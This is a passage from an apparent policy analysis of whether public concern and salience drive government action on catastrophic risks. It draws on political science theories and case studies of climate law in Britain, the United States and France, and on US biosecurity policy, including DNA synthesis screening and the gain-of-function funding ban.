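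Business can still win when an issue gets publicity. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business associations helped defeat a popular initiative on inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Swiss business was also united on executive pay and immigration, but lost. The article also cites research on Denmark in which powerful trade unions, too, benefit from quiet deals.

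The Danish case matters for catastrophic risks because it shows that the insiders need not be companies. Quiet politics could produce strong safeguards when the experts are scientists and officials who want them, but it should produce weak or voluntary ones when the experts work for the firms that would bear the cost. Culpepper's cases are all about economic interests, though, and managers always knew what they stood to lose from a takeover. Nobody has tested the theory as carefully on dangers that might never happen.

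### Scarce attention and sudden change

Government officials can work on thousands of subjects at once, but a president or a legislature can deal seriously with only a few. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to study how subjects in health and transport reached the top of the agenda. He concluded that officials must see a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood must be favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called such moments policy windows, and they often close quickly.

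A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm, can create an opportunity for policy change by making a problem impossible to overlook. But Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, found that their effect on official agendas depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why the resulting changes are often so large. They traced several issues over decades, including civilian nuclear power. After the Second World War, a small circle of officials, scientists, companies and sympathetic members of Congress ran nuclear policy with little interference. Then opponents drew attention to safety and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, which the industry's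 allies did not control. After a long period of little change, support for the industry collapsed within a few years.

Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. The thermostatic model in the table closes the gap fastest at the start and then slows down, while punctuated equilibrium predicts years of little change and then a sudden, large shift. The two are compatible if *b* jumps when an issue becomes salient. As in Downs's account of fading attention, a short period of interest can have lasting effects. Punctuated equilibrium explains the size of changes better than it predicts their timing.

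### Does opinion cause the policy?

A match between opinion and policy doesn't show that one caused the other. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they used historical records, and other explanations are hard to exclude.

Voters may be taking their policy views from politicians. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters often adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support, and that they switch politicians over policy less often than theories of democracy assume. The party gap on AI may have opened this way.

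Events can also make it hard to tell whether public opinion changed policy. A deadly laboratory leak would frighten voters and legislators at the same time, and a law passed a month later would look like a response to public opinion even if no legislator had read a poll. Successful policy also lowers public demand for more of it (the thermostat effect), so a researcher comparing countries might find the strongest measures where the public seems least interested and wrongly conclude that opinion has no effect.

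Experiments can avoid these problems. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special summer session of the state legislature to consider his spending proposals. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that the legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their district. Because the recipients were chosen at random, neither events nor party leadership can explain the difference.

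The experiment informed legislators about public opinion without making the issue more salient to voters. Legislators may therefore fail to follow opinion on low-salience issues partly because they don't know what it is. But the experiment covered only one session of one small legislature, and a letter containing poll results might also have made legislators feel watched.

A later, larger attempt had much less success. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents wanted. The New Mexico legislators had received results on proposals they were about to vote on, which may be why they used them.

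Legislators can badly misjudge public opinion. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians, in 2012 and 2014, to estimate support in their districts for policies on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted their legislators more often in those years. If so, a small group that writes letters can influence what legislators believe more than a large majority that only answers polls. If a threat worries 70% of people but almost none of them contact their legislators, a legislator could easily conclude that nobody cares.

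Legislators may also act on opinions that voters don't hold yet. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider whether an issue could be used against them later. A member who votes to cut pandemic funding risks no anger today but might face a lot after an outbreak. This gives politicians a reason to act on threats that almost nobody is thinking about. That incentive is weakened by Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters did not reward spending on preparedness, so a legislator may reasonably expect more credit for funding relief after a disaster.

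### Rival predictions

These theories make different predictions about a catastrophic risk that few people name unprompted, even if many say it worries them.

| View | What should happen while salience is low | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters drive policy mainly on salient issues | Weak measures, even when polls show large majorities for strong ones | Strong measures with no rise in salience, or none after a large and lasting rise |
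| Thermostatic model | Small steps that leave most of the demand unmet | Large changes in policy that bear no relation to earlier demand |
| Quiet politics | Whatever the best-organised insiders want, whether strong or weak | Costly rules imposed on a united industry while few voters are watching |
| Agenda-setting | Long stretches with little change, then a burst when a problem, a proposal and the political mood line up | Steady change, or no action when all three were in place |
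| Politicians lead opinion | Governments act first, and their supporters come to approve | Policy changes after opinion does, against the wishes of party leaders |

Several of these predictions overlap. If an industry opposes a costly safeguard that most people like but few think about, nearly every view in the table predicts that little will happen, so weak rules in such a case are almost no help in deciding which view is right. Cases where experts and industry both wanted a safeguard but the public ignored it, as has happened in biosecurity, are more informative. Quiet politics predicts that the safeguard will pass, while a simple theory of voter pressure predicts that it won't. Cases where voters paid sustained attention to a threat but organised interests still resisted, as with climate change, are equally useful.

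Because concern about AI has risen quickly, researchers can test over time whether policy responds. The thermostatic example implies only a modest response if people are more worried but still rank other problems higher. A large policy change would then need another explanation, such as a focusing event or pressure from inside the industry. The order of events will help researchers distinguish these explanations, provided they measure salience as well as concern and record what companies and officials wanted before the public became involved.

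## What has public concern achieved on climate change?

Large majorities have worried about climate change for decades, but few people have named it unprompted as a top problem. Governments have sometimes acted anyway, so salience alone does not decide policy. Britain has had legally binding limits on its emissions since 2008. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022, then repealed much of it in 2025.

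### How much people want done

In 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about global warming as part of its World Poll. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it. Willingness to pay was higher in the poorest fifth of countries (78%) than in the richest fifth (62%).

Survey answers predict behaviour to some extent, even though respondents don't have to act on them. In an American test, people who said they would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. The 89% figure deserves more caution because the question didn't mention a specific policy or cost. Similarly, more than 80% of people in 20 countries wanted global climate policies, according to Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate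 policy, study finds* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2021 and 2023.

Salience has been much lower. *Public opinion on climate change* sorted 787 people surveyed in Britain in 2018 into five groups by their beliefs, priorities and support for government action. The two largest groups firmly believed the climate was changing, but the issue had low salience for them. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, compared surveys from 2020 and 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, and found that worries about security and the cost of living had made climate change a slightly lower priority.

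In the United States, 39% of adults called climate change a very big problem for the country in April 2026, which put it ninth of the 13 problems that Pew Research Center asked about. A month earlier, 60% had said the federal government was doing too little about it. Among Democrats, 87% said this, compared with 31% of Republicans (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Republicans also differed by age, with 48% of those under 30 wanting more federal action, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

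American demand for climate action has moved roughly as the thermostatic model predicts. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans saying the government did too little fell from 67% in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, to 56% in 2023, under Joe Biden, then rose to 60% in 2026. It remains below its 2018 level even though Trump's second administration has cut climate policy faster than his first. The share has fallen by no more than four points in either party since 2018, so some of the seven-point overall drop must come from a change in how many people side with each party.

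### Britain's Climate Change Act

The idea for the Act came from a conversation between two staff members of the campaign group Friends of the Earth in late 2004. Britain was going to miss its 2010 target, and one of them, Bryony Worthington, thought single-year targets were a poor way to set policy, because emissions could take any path to the target and rise again afterwards. She wanted the law to limit total emissions over successive five-year periods. Carter and Childs give this account in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* and describe the environment's salience at the time as low. When the group launched its campaign in May 2005, it published a poll in which 73% of people said the government wasn't doing enough about climate change. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, nevertheless rejected the need for a new law.

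Friends of the Earth concentrated on individual members of Parliament. It says that nearly 200,000 people contacted their MP, which is less than half a percent of the electorate but about 300 for each MP. Some energy companies joined environmental groups in asking the prime minister for annual targets, because the companies wanted certainty before investing in low-carbon technology. Business opposition was therefore less united than in 1999, when companies lobbied fiercely against a tax on their energy use.

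The decisive change came in December 2005, when David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives and used the environment to soften his party's image. Within weeks, Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next Labour prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, call what followed a "competitive consensus", in which each party tried to look greener than the other. In March 2006, the government expected the new measures in its climate programme to cut emissions by two or three million tonnes a year. In its 2009 plan to meet the new Act's targets, it expected cuts of more than nine million.

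The share of people who named the environment among the country's most important issues rose during this period, peaking at just under a fifth in early 2007 in Ipsos MORI's monthly polls. But it had fallen well below that peak by October 2008, when MPs held their final vote six weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Only three MPs opposed the bill, according to The Independent's *A decade on from the Climate Change Act*. Both main parties had already committed themselves, and neither wanted to be the one to back out.

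Public concern seems to have mattered here mainly because party leaders thought they could win votes with it. Campaigners supplied the proposal and made sure MPs heard from supporters. Both accounts come partly from insiders. Mike Childs worked on the campaign and Michael Jacobs was Brown's environmental adviser, so the accounts may give activists and ministers too much credit. But the order of events supports them, because the government refused a law when the proposal had support only in polls, and changed its mind after the opposition took up the issue.

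As public attention faded and the economic slump continued, ministers began to reconsider the cost of the targets, according to Gillard and Lock (2016). The Act survived, and the next government used it to set an ambitious limit on emissions for the 2020s. But *The politics of climate change in the UK* (Carter, 2014) describes growing criticism from the political right that weakened Cameron's own commitment. In October 2025, the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they returned to power.

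### America's climate law and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in tax credits, for clean electricity, electric cars, factories and home improvements. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it. In a New York Times and Siena College poll that July, 1% of voters named climate change the country's most important problem.

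In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who called climate change a very big problem fell while Congress worked on the bill.

| Date | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 47% | 71% | 19% | Democrats were drafting a large climate and spending bill |
| May 2022 | 42% | 63% | 16% | The Inflation Reduction Act was three months away |
| May 2024 | 36% | 58% | 12% | The tax credits were in force |
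| February 2025 | 41% | 67% | 13% | Trump had just returned to office |
| November 2025 | 36% | 59% | 11% | Congress had cut the credits in July |
| April 2026 | 39% | 63% | 14% | The United States had left the Paris climate agreement in January |

In May 2022, 70% of Americans called inflation a very big problem, which helps explain why the climate law was named the Inflation Reduction Act. Democratic leaders and climate groups had been pushing for a climate law since the 2020 election, and most Democratic voters cared about climate change. The last obstacle was Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, a coal state. He had blocked an earlier version and agreed to this one after winning concessions for oil and gas. National opinion hardly changed in the weeks before he agreed, so it can't explain why he agreed when he did.

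The law also used subsidies instead of a carbon tax, so few voters could point to anything it cost them. But few noticed the benefits either. In a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll a year later, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the law.

In July 2025, Republicans used a budget law to end the credits for electric cars and home improvements and to phase out those for wind and solar power. The cuts saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay for tax reductions. This bill also passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Earlier in the year, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter defending the energy credits, many of which were paying for factories in Republican districts, but nearly all of the signers voted for the final bill. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture,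 which were backed by companies that Republicans were willing to listen to, largely survived.

A rise in public hostility to climate policy didn't cause the repeal. In autumn 2025, 59% of Americans said the federal government had a great deal of responsibility for reducing warming, according to Muhlenberg College (2025). The withdrawal from the Paris agreement went further against public opinion. Kennedy and Pula found that 73% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, supported taking part in international efforts on climate change, though the question did not name the Paris agreement and some Republicans may have wanted a different agreement. Republican leaders could ignore this majority because few of their voters cared much about the issue. Change Research (2026) found in March that 10% of Republican voters called federal action on climate change extremely or very important, compared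 with 86% of Democrats.

### Protests over fuel prices

Voters can turn against a carbon tax when they notice its cost, as happened in France. The government had planned to raise its carbon tax from €44.60 to €55 a tonne in January 2019, adding a few cents to each litre of fuel. In November 2018, more than a quarter of a million people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. No party or union led the protesters, and most of the public sympathised with them. The government dropped the increase within three weeks.

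French people still cared about the climate. A petition launched that December in support of suing the state for doing too little about climate change gathered two million signatures within about a month. Climate change was probably more salient in France then than in the United States in 2022, but the price of fuel was even more salient.

In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on a carbon tax whose revenue the government would divide equally among adults. Most households would have gained money, but most people didn't believe the refund would cover what they paid in tax, and about 70% opposed the plan. This suggests that people opposed it out of distrust as well as concern about cost.

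Britain had a similar experience in September 2000, when hauliers and farmers protesting about fuel prices blocked supplies until petrol pumps ran dry. *Article 3 of 20* (Hudson, 2021) quotes Carter as saying that the Conservatives then led Labour in the polls for two months, the only time Labour was behind in its first term. Carter and Childs report that the protest, together with the business lobbying of 1999, made Labour's leaders extremely cautious about climate policy for several years. A short protest over fuel prices therefore influenced policy more than years of widespread but quiet concern about climate change.

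### Does climate policy follow opinion across countries?

These cases are famous, and famous cases may be unusual. Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, looked for a general pattern in the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010. They counted the climate policies that each national government adopted each year, which ranged from none to 16. Comparable polls didn't exist for all six countries, so they measured opinion from statements in two newspapers per country that called for more or less climate protection:

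$$\text{opinion} = \frac{\text{claims for} - \text{claims against}}{\text{all claims}}$$

With 60 claims for climate protection and 40 against, the score would be 0.2. Salience was the share of all articles that covered climate change.

A shift from evenly divided claims (0) to unanimous support (1) was associated with about 4.5 more policies that year. No country is likely to see a shift that large, and a rise from 0 to 0.2 would be associated with about 0.9 more. The results for salience alone were less consistent. For particular targets, such as buildings or renewable energy, Schaffer and colleagues found that a rise in favourable claims had a larger effect when coverage of that target was also rising, which fits the theory that salience strengthens the influence of opinion. Cabinets made up entirely of left-wing parties also adopted about four more policies a year than cabinets with no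 left-wing parties.

However, claims in newspapers often come from campaigners, scientists and business groups, so the study may measure organised pressure as much as public opinion. Schaffer and colleagues left out statements by members of the government and claims made after a policy had passed, but campaigners may still speak up because they know a bill is coming. In the model that combined opinion and salience, the measures explained only about 11% of the variation within countries over time.

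Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward (2017), in *Public opinion and environmental policy output*, used polls from European democracies between 1974 and 2015. They measured the yearly change in how important people thought it was to fight pollution, on a four-point scale. The predicted number of new renewable energy policies was 0.79 per year after the largest shift against environmental protection and 1.56 per year after the largest shift in favour.

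The apparent doubling comes from comparing extremes, which the estimates imply are more than two points apart on a four-point scale. Such a wide gap is hard to believe for changes in a whole country's average within a year, and some of it may come from combining two differently worded questions. A more typical shift, of one standard deviation, would be associated with about 0.17 more policies a year, or one extra policy every six years. Adding opinion to the model improved its predictions only slightly, cutting the average error from 46.3% to 44.5%.

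Other studies also link public concern to the adoption of climate policies. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, in *The importance of salience*, found that American states were more likely to adopt climate policies where people saw climate change as a problem and paid more attention to environmental issues. In the Gallup World Poll data, countries where more people thought their fellow citizens should fight global warming had passed more climate laws, but the correlation was only 0.20, so these views account for about 4% of the variation between countries. Public opinion probably has a small effect on how many climate policies governments adopt. None of these studies shows how opinion affects the strength of those policies, because they count a minor labeling rule for refrigerators the same as a national carbon tax.

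### Why so much concern produces so little action

Immediate costs are part of the answer. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for a climate policy depended mainly on whether people thought it would work, hurt the poor, or leave their own household worse off. Knowing more about the dangers of climate change made much less difference, so raising concern further might do little for an unpopular tax. But immediate costs can't explain the American repeal, which took subsidies away from people buying electric cars and solar panels.

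Organised opposition explains more of the American record. Robert Brulle, a sociologist, calculated that organisations spent over $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, and that fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one. This doesn't prove that opponents influenced Congress, since some companies lobbied for climate bills. Leah Stokes's *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) traces how electricity companies and their allies underestimated clean energy laws in several states when they passed, then later weakened them. Public concern may help to pass a law, but opponents can keep trying to weaken it after most voters have stopped paying attention.

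Party polarisation then determines how long a law lasts. In the early 2000s, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. Now 28% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats say so, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*. Lockwood and Lockwood's *How Do Right-Wing Populist Parties Influence Climate and Renewable Energy Policies?* found that these parties had a large negative effect on climate policy when they held power in wealthy democracies between 2007 and 2018. Polarisation overlaps with organised opposition, because fossil fuel companies funded many of the groups that persuaded conservatives to doubt the science.

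People also underestimate how many others support action. In the 125-country poll, respondents guessed on average that 43% of their fellow citizens would give 1% of their income, when 69% said they would. Policymakers' guesses were even lower, at 37%, according to Oxford Smith School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* (2025). This could make politicians too timid. But people underestimated support in nearly every country, including those with strong climate policies, so these low guesses can't explain why some governments did more than others. Politicians may also be guessing how many people would still support a policy once they had to pay for it, and a low guess isn't unreasonable after the yellow vest protests.

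### How far AI and biology resemble climate change

The number of people who have to change what they do is very different. Cutting emissions affects nearly every driver, farmer, factory and power station in the world. By contrast, only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, and a limited number of laboratories and DNA suppliers handle the most dangerous biological work. Governments could in principle regulate them without asking most voters to give up anything they would notice, so a revolt like the one in France is less likely. (Natural pandemics are closer to climate change in this respect, because reducing them involves farms, wildlife markets and health systems everywhere.)

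Having few companies to regulate also creates a political problem, because each has a lot to lose and good reason to lobby. A small group like that usually does well when the public is paying little attention. Voters might still come to see a downside to AI rules if they believed the rules were delaying new medicines or letting another country get ahead.

The British and American laws also suggest that cross-party support matters more for a law's survival than high public concern. Britain's Act has lasted through several changes of government, while most of the American credits for wind, solar and electric cars lasted about three years. The growing gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI could therefore make AI rules less likely to last, although that gap is still much narrower than the one on climate change.

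Subsidies for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries created companies that profit from cutting emissions and now lobby to keep the policies. Biosecurity mostly lacks this kind of business support. Some firms sell vaccines, diagnostic tests or AI security services, but there is little profit in preventing a pandemic. Advocates of prevention therefore have to rely more on officials, scientists and charities to defend their measures when public interest fades.

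## How much biosecurity policy has been made without public attention?

Governments have written most of their biosecurity rules when few voters were paying attention, but made their biggest spending decisions during emergencies. Public attention to disease rises and falls much more sharply than attention to climate change, so biosecurity is a good test of whether policy changes with public attention.

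### Spending after the anthrax letters and during COVID-19

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. That October, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. Congress approved a bioterrorism law in May 2002 with one vote against, and annual federal spending on civilian biodefence grew from less than $1 billion to several billion.

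Project BioShield followed in 2004. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for smallpox or anthrax, because they might never sell any. Under BioShield the government promised to buy such products, and Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years. Far fewer people named terrorism as a top concern by then, but only two members of Congress voted against the law. Because Congress had committed the money in advance, the funding continued after public concern fell.

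The alarm also led the government to direct money towards defending against the kind of attack that had just happened. The first large BioShield contract was for a new anthrax vaccine, and the government cancelled it in 2006 after the company fell behind. More laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens, and GAO warned in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for overseeing them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender of the letters had worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so the growth in laboratories brought its own risks.

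COVID-19 brought far more money. In March 2020, Congress approved $8.3 billion for the health emergency and then about $2.2 trillion more, most of it for households and businesses. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May, paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had finished, and regulators authorised the first in December. Officials could move this fast partly because of work done in calmer years. Congress had created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which held many of the contracts, in 2006. Scientists had also been developing mRNA vaccines for years with little public notice.

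Neither surge proves that pressure from voters produced the spending, because legislators lived through the same events, and staff in a Senate office had opened one of the anthrax letters. But legislators have never approved nearly this much money when public attention was low.

### The $65 billion plan

In September 2021, the Biden White House published a plan to spend about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic. One aim was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus. The plan failed, but not because people had forgotten about disease, since COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day when the plan was published.

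The White House wanted at least the first $15 billion included in the large spending bill that Democrats were then drafting. The House kept only a small part of that, and the Senate never passed the bill. Its replacement, the Inflation Reduction Act, funded clean energy but no pandemic programme. In 2022, President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years, and Congress didn't provide that either. That December, Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which cost very little.

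Climate policy and pandemic preparedness competed for space in the same bill. Climate policy had the support of organised groups and many committed Democratic voters, while preparedness had experts and officials but no comparable group of voters. Some Republicans also argued that health agencies should first spend the COVID-19 money they already had. Even so, this is the case where a lack of public attention to the next pandemic most plausibly hurt preparedness.

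Spread evenly, the plan would have cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave about $1 billion to BARDA, $0.8 billion to BioShield and $1 billion to the national stockpile of medicines, and it kept the amounts much the same in 2025. These categories don't match the plan's exactly, but Congress clearly never provided the new money. In August 2025, the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The White House office has weakened too, and the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump in September to restore the office's capacity.

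### How the main preparedness law lapsed

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act is the legal basis for BARDA, for the stockpile, and for programmes that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. Congress passed it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, according to Medtech Insight's *What Should Be Included In PAHPA's Reauthorization?* Congress has to renew it every few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) notes that recent emergencies prompted changes in both renewals, in 2013 and 2019.

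Few Americans were thinking about pandemics in 2018. That year, a Senate committee voted 22 to 1 in favor of renewing the law, as Pink Sheet reported in *Biodefense Bill Moving In Senate; Still Debate Over Best Approach For Flu*. The law expired that autumn, and President Trump signed the renewal the following June, about six months before the first known cases of COVID-19.

The next renewal stalled, even though every member of Congress had just lived through a pandemic. The House version left its subcommittee on a party-line vote in 2023, and PharmaVoice warned that disputed additions could stop it from passing. The law expired that September. By November, arguments about COVID-19 had blocked the effort, according to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023), although more than 100 organisations, including the American Hospital Association (AHA), were pressing Congress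 to act. Axios (2024) reported that repeated budget deadlines and disagreement over drug shortages were still delaying it in January 2024.

Congress extended several provisions until September 2025 but has not passed a full renewal. The law was still lapsed when Reiling (2026) marked its anniversary in March in *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*. Congress can keep funding a programme whose authorisation has expired, but a lapse leaves some legal powers in doubt and makes neglect easier. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) pointed out in February that the federal advisory council on drug-resistant bacteria, which the 2019 renewal had authorised, had not met since early 2025.

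The law passed comfortably when almost no one was paying attention, but failed after the worst pandemic in a century. COVID-19 had made preparedness more familiar but also more partisan, and this partisan attention hurt the law's chances. It also failed partly because Congress has been passing unusually few bills on any subject.

### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Rules on synthetic DNA have developed with almost no public involvement. Laboratories order strands of DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

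Scientists and companies acted before governments did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its account in 2002, when researchers in New York State assembled working poliovirus from synthetic material. Blue Heron Biotech was among the first companies to screen nucleic acid orders, and after the anthrax letters it agreed to test screening software. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices.

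The companies also had commercial reasons to want sensible regulation in place before an accident or attack led to more loosely worded laws. A 2004 law had made it a serious crime to synthesise smallpox without permission, but it defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine.

In December 2006, a government advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and suggested that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which they could update more easily, and published it in 2010. Technical problems also gave reason for caution. Scientists didn't agree on how to define a dangerous sequence, and having people check false alarms was expensive.

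Federal activity then increased sharply. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. They attribute the increase to industry support, worries about AI and officials' warnings about foreign weapons programmes, and also argue that the pandemic made biosecurity salient. Their list supports that last point only weakly, because it contains nothing between September 2018 and August 2022, which includes the whole period when COVID-19 dominated Gallup's polls. But policy takes time to write, and the pandemic may have changed officials' minds long after it left the headlines. The 18 actions include letters, reports and bills that never passed, and none is a federal law.

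AI tools might help someone design a pathogen, but that person would still need the physical DNA, so AI gave officials a new reason to screen DNA synthesis. President Biden's executive order on AI led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump revoked the AI order, but in May 2025 he told officials to replace the framework with a stronger one within 90 days.

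They finished 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic sequence) and verify their customers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of taking suppliers' word that they work.
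- Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't approved, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) mostly welcomed the policy but listed other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the minimum length for screening left room for evasion, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that many benchtop machines already in use fall outside the rules. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

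Closing the funding gap requires a law. In January 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The idea came partly from a national commission on biotechnology, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, the Foundation for American Innovation announced. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes a campaigning organisation's goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by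 2030. Neither the Senate bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by mid-November.

The industry has asked for regulation, which is unusual, because careful suppliers lose business to competitors that skip the checks. This is what we would expect from quiet politics when the best-informed insiders want a safeguard. Other governments have also acted with little public attention. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms.

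Getting a policy therefore did not require public attention. The lack of attention may still have caused delay, since the current version will take full effect nearly 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation on federal funding.

### The ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function policy also grew out of an argument among scientists. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and years of dispute over the bird flu experiments, the US government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through it. Few voters knew about this. The rules were narrow and depended heavily on the agencies that funded the research.

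The dispute over COVID-19's origin changed the politics of biosecurity. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within 120 days, but they took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent board will review borderline proposals, and a scientist or university that fails to report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

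The ban doesn't yet cover privately funded research, which would require a new law, according to the policy. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the May 2025 pause stays in force until they have issued it and set up the new reviews. The pause had stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics told the outlet that tuberculosis was an odd target because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

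Some of the doubts came from people who had wanted tighter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky experiments, thought the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gronvall said the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The microbiologists' society argued that the broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities instead. Scientists who depend on these grants have an obvious interest in opposing a ban, but Lipsitch's objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

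The pressure for this policy came from Republican politicians and the voters who shared their anger about the pandemic, not from the wider public. Few people mentioned disease in Gallup's polls in 2025, and most likely voters said they were unfamiliar with gain-of-function research. In a statement, the health department (HHS) presented the policy as fulfilling President Trump's commitment. The day after its release, Anthony Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing on the pandemic, as AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported.

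Partisan attention led to an outright ban on funding, which a decade of expert argument had not achieved. It probably also made the rules worse, because a government that has to show it is tough on a hated kind of research gains little politically from defining that research narrowly.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

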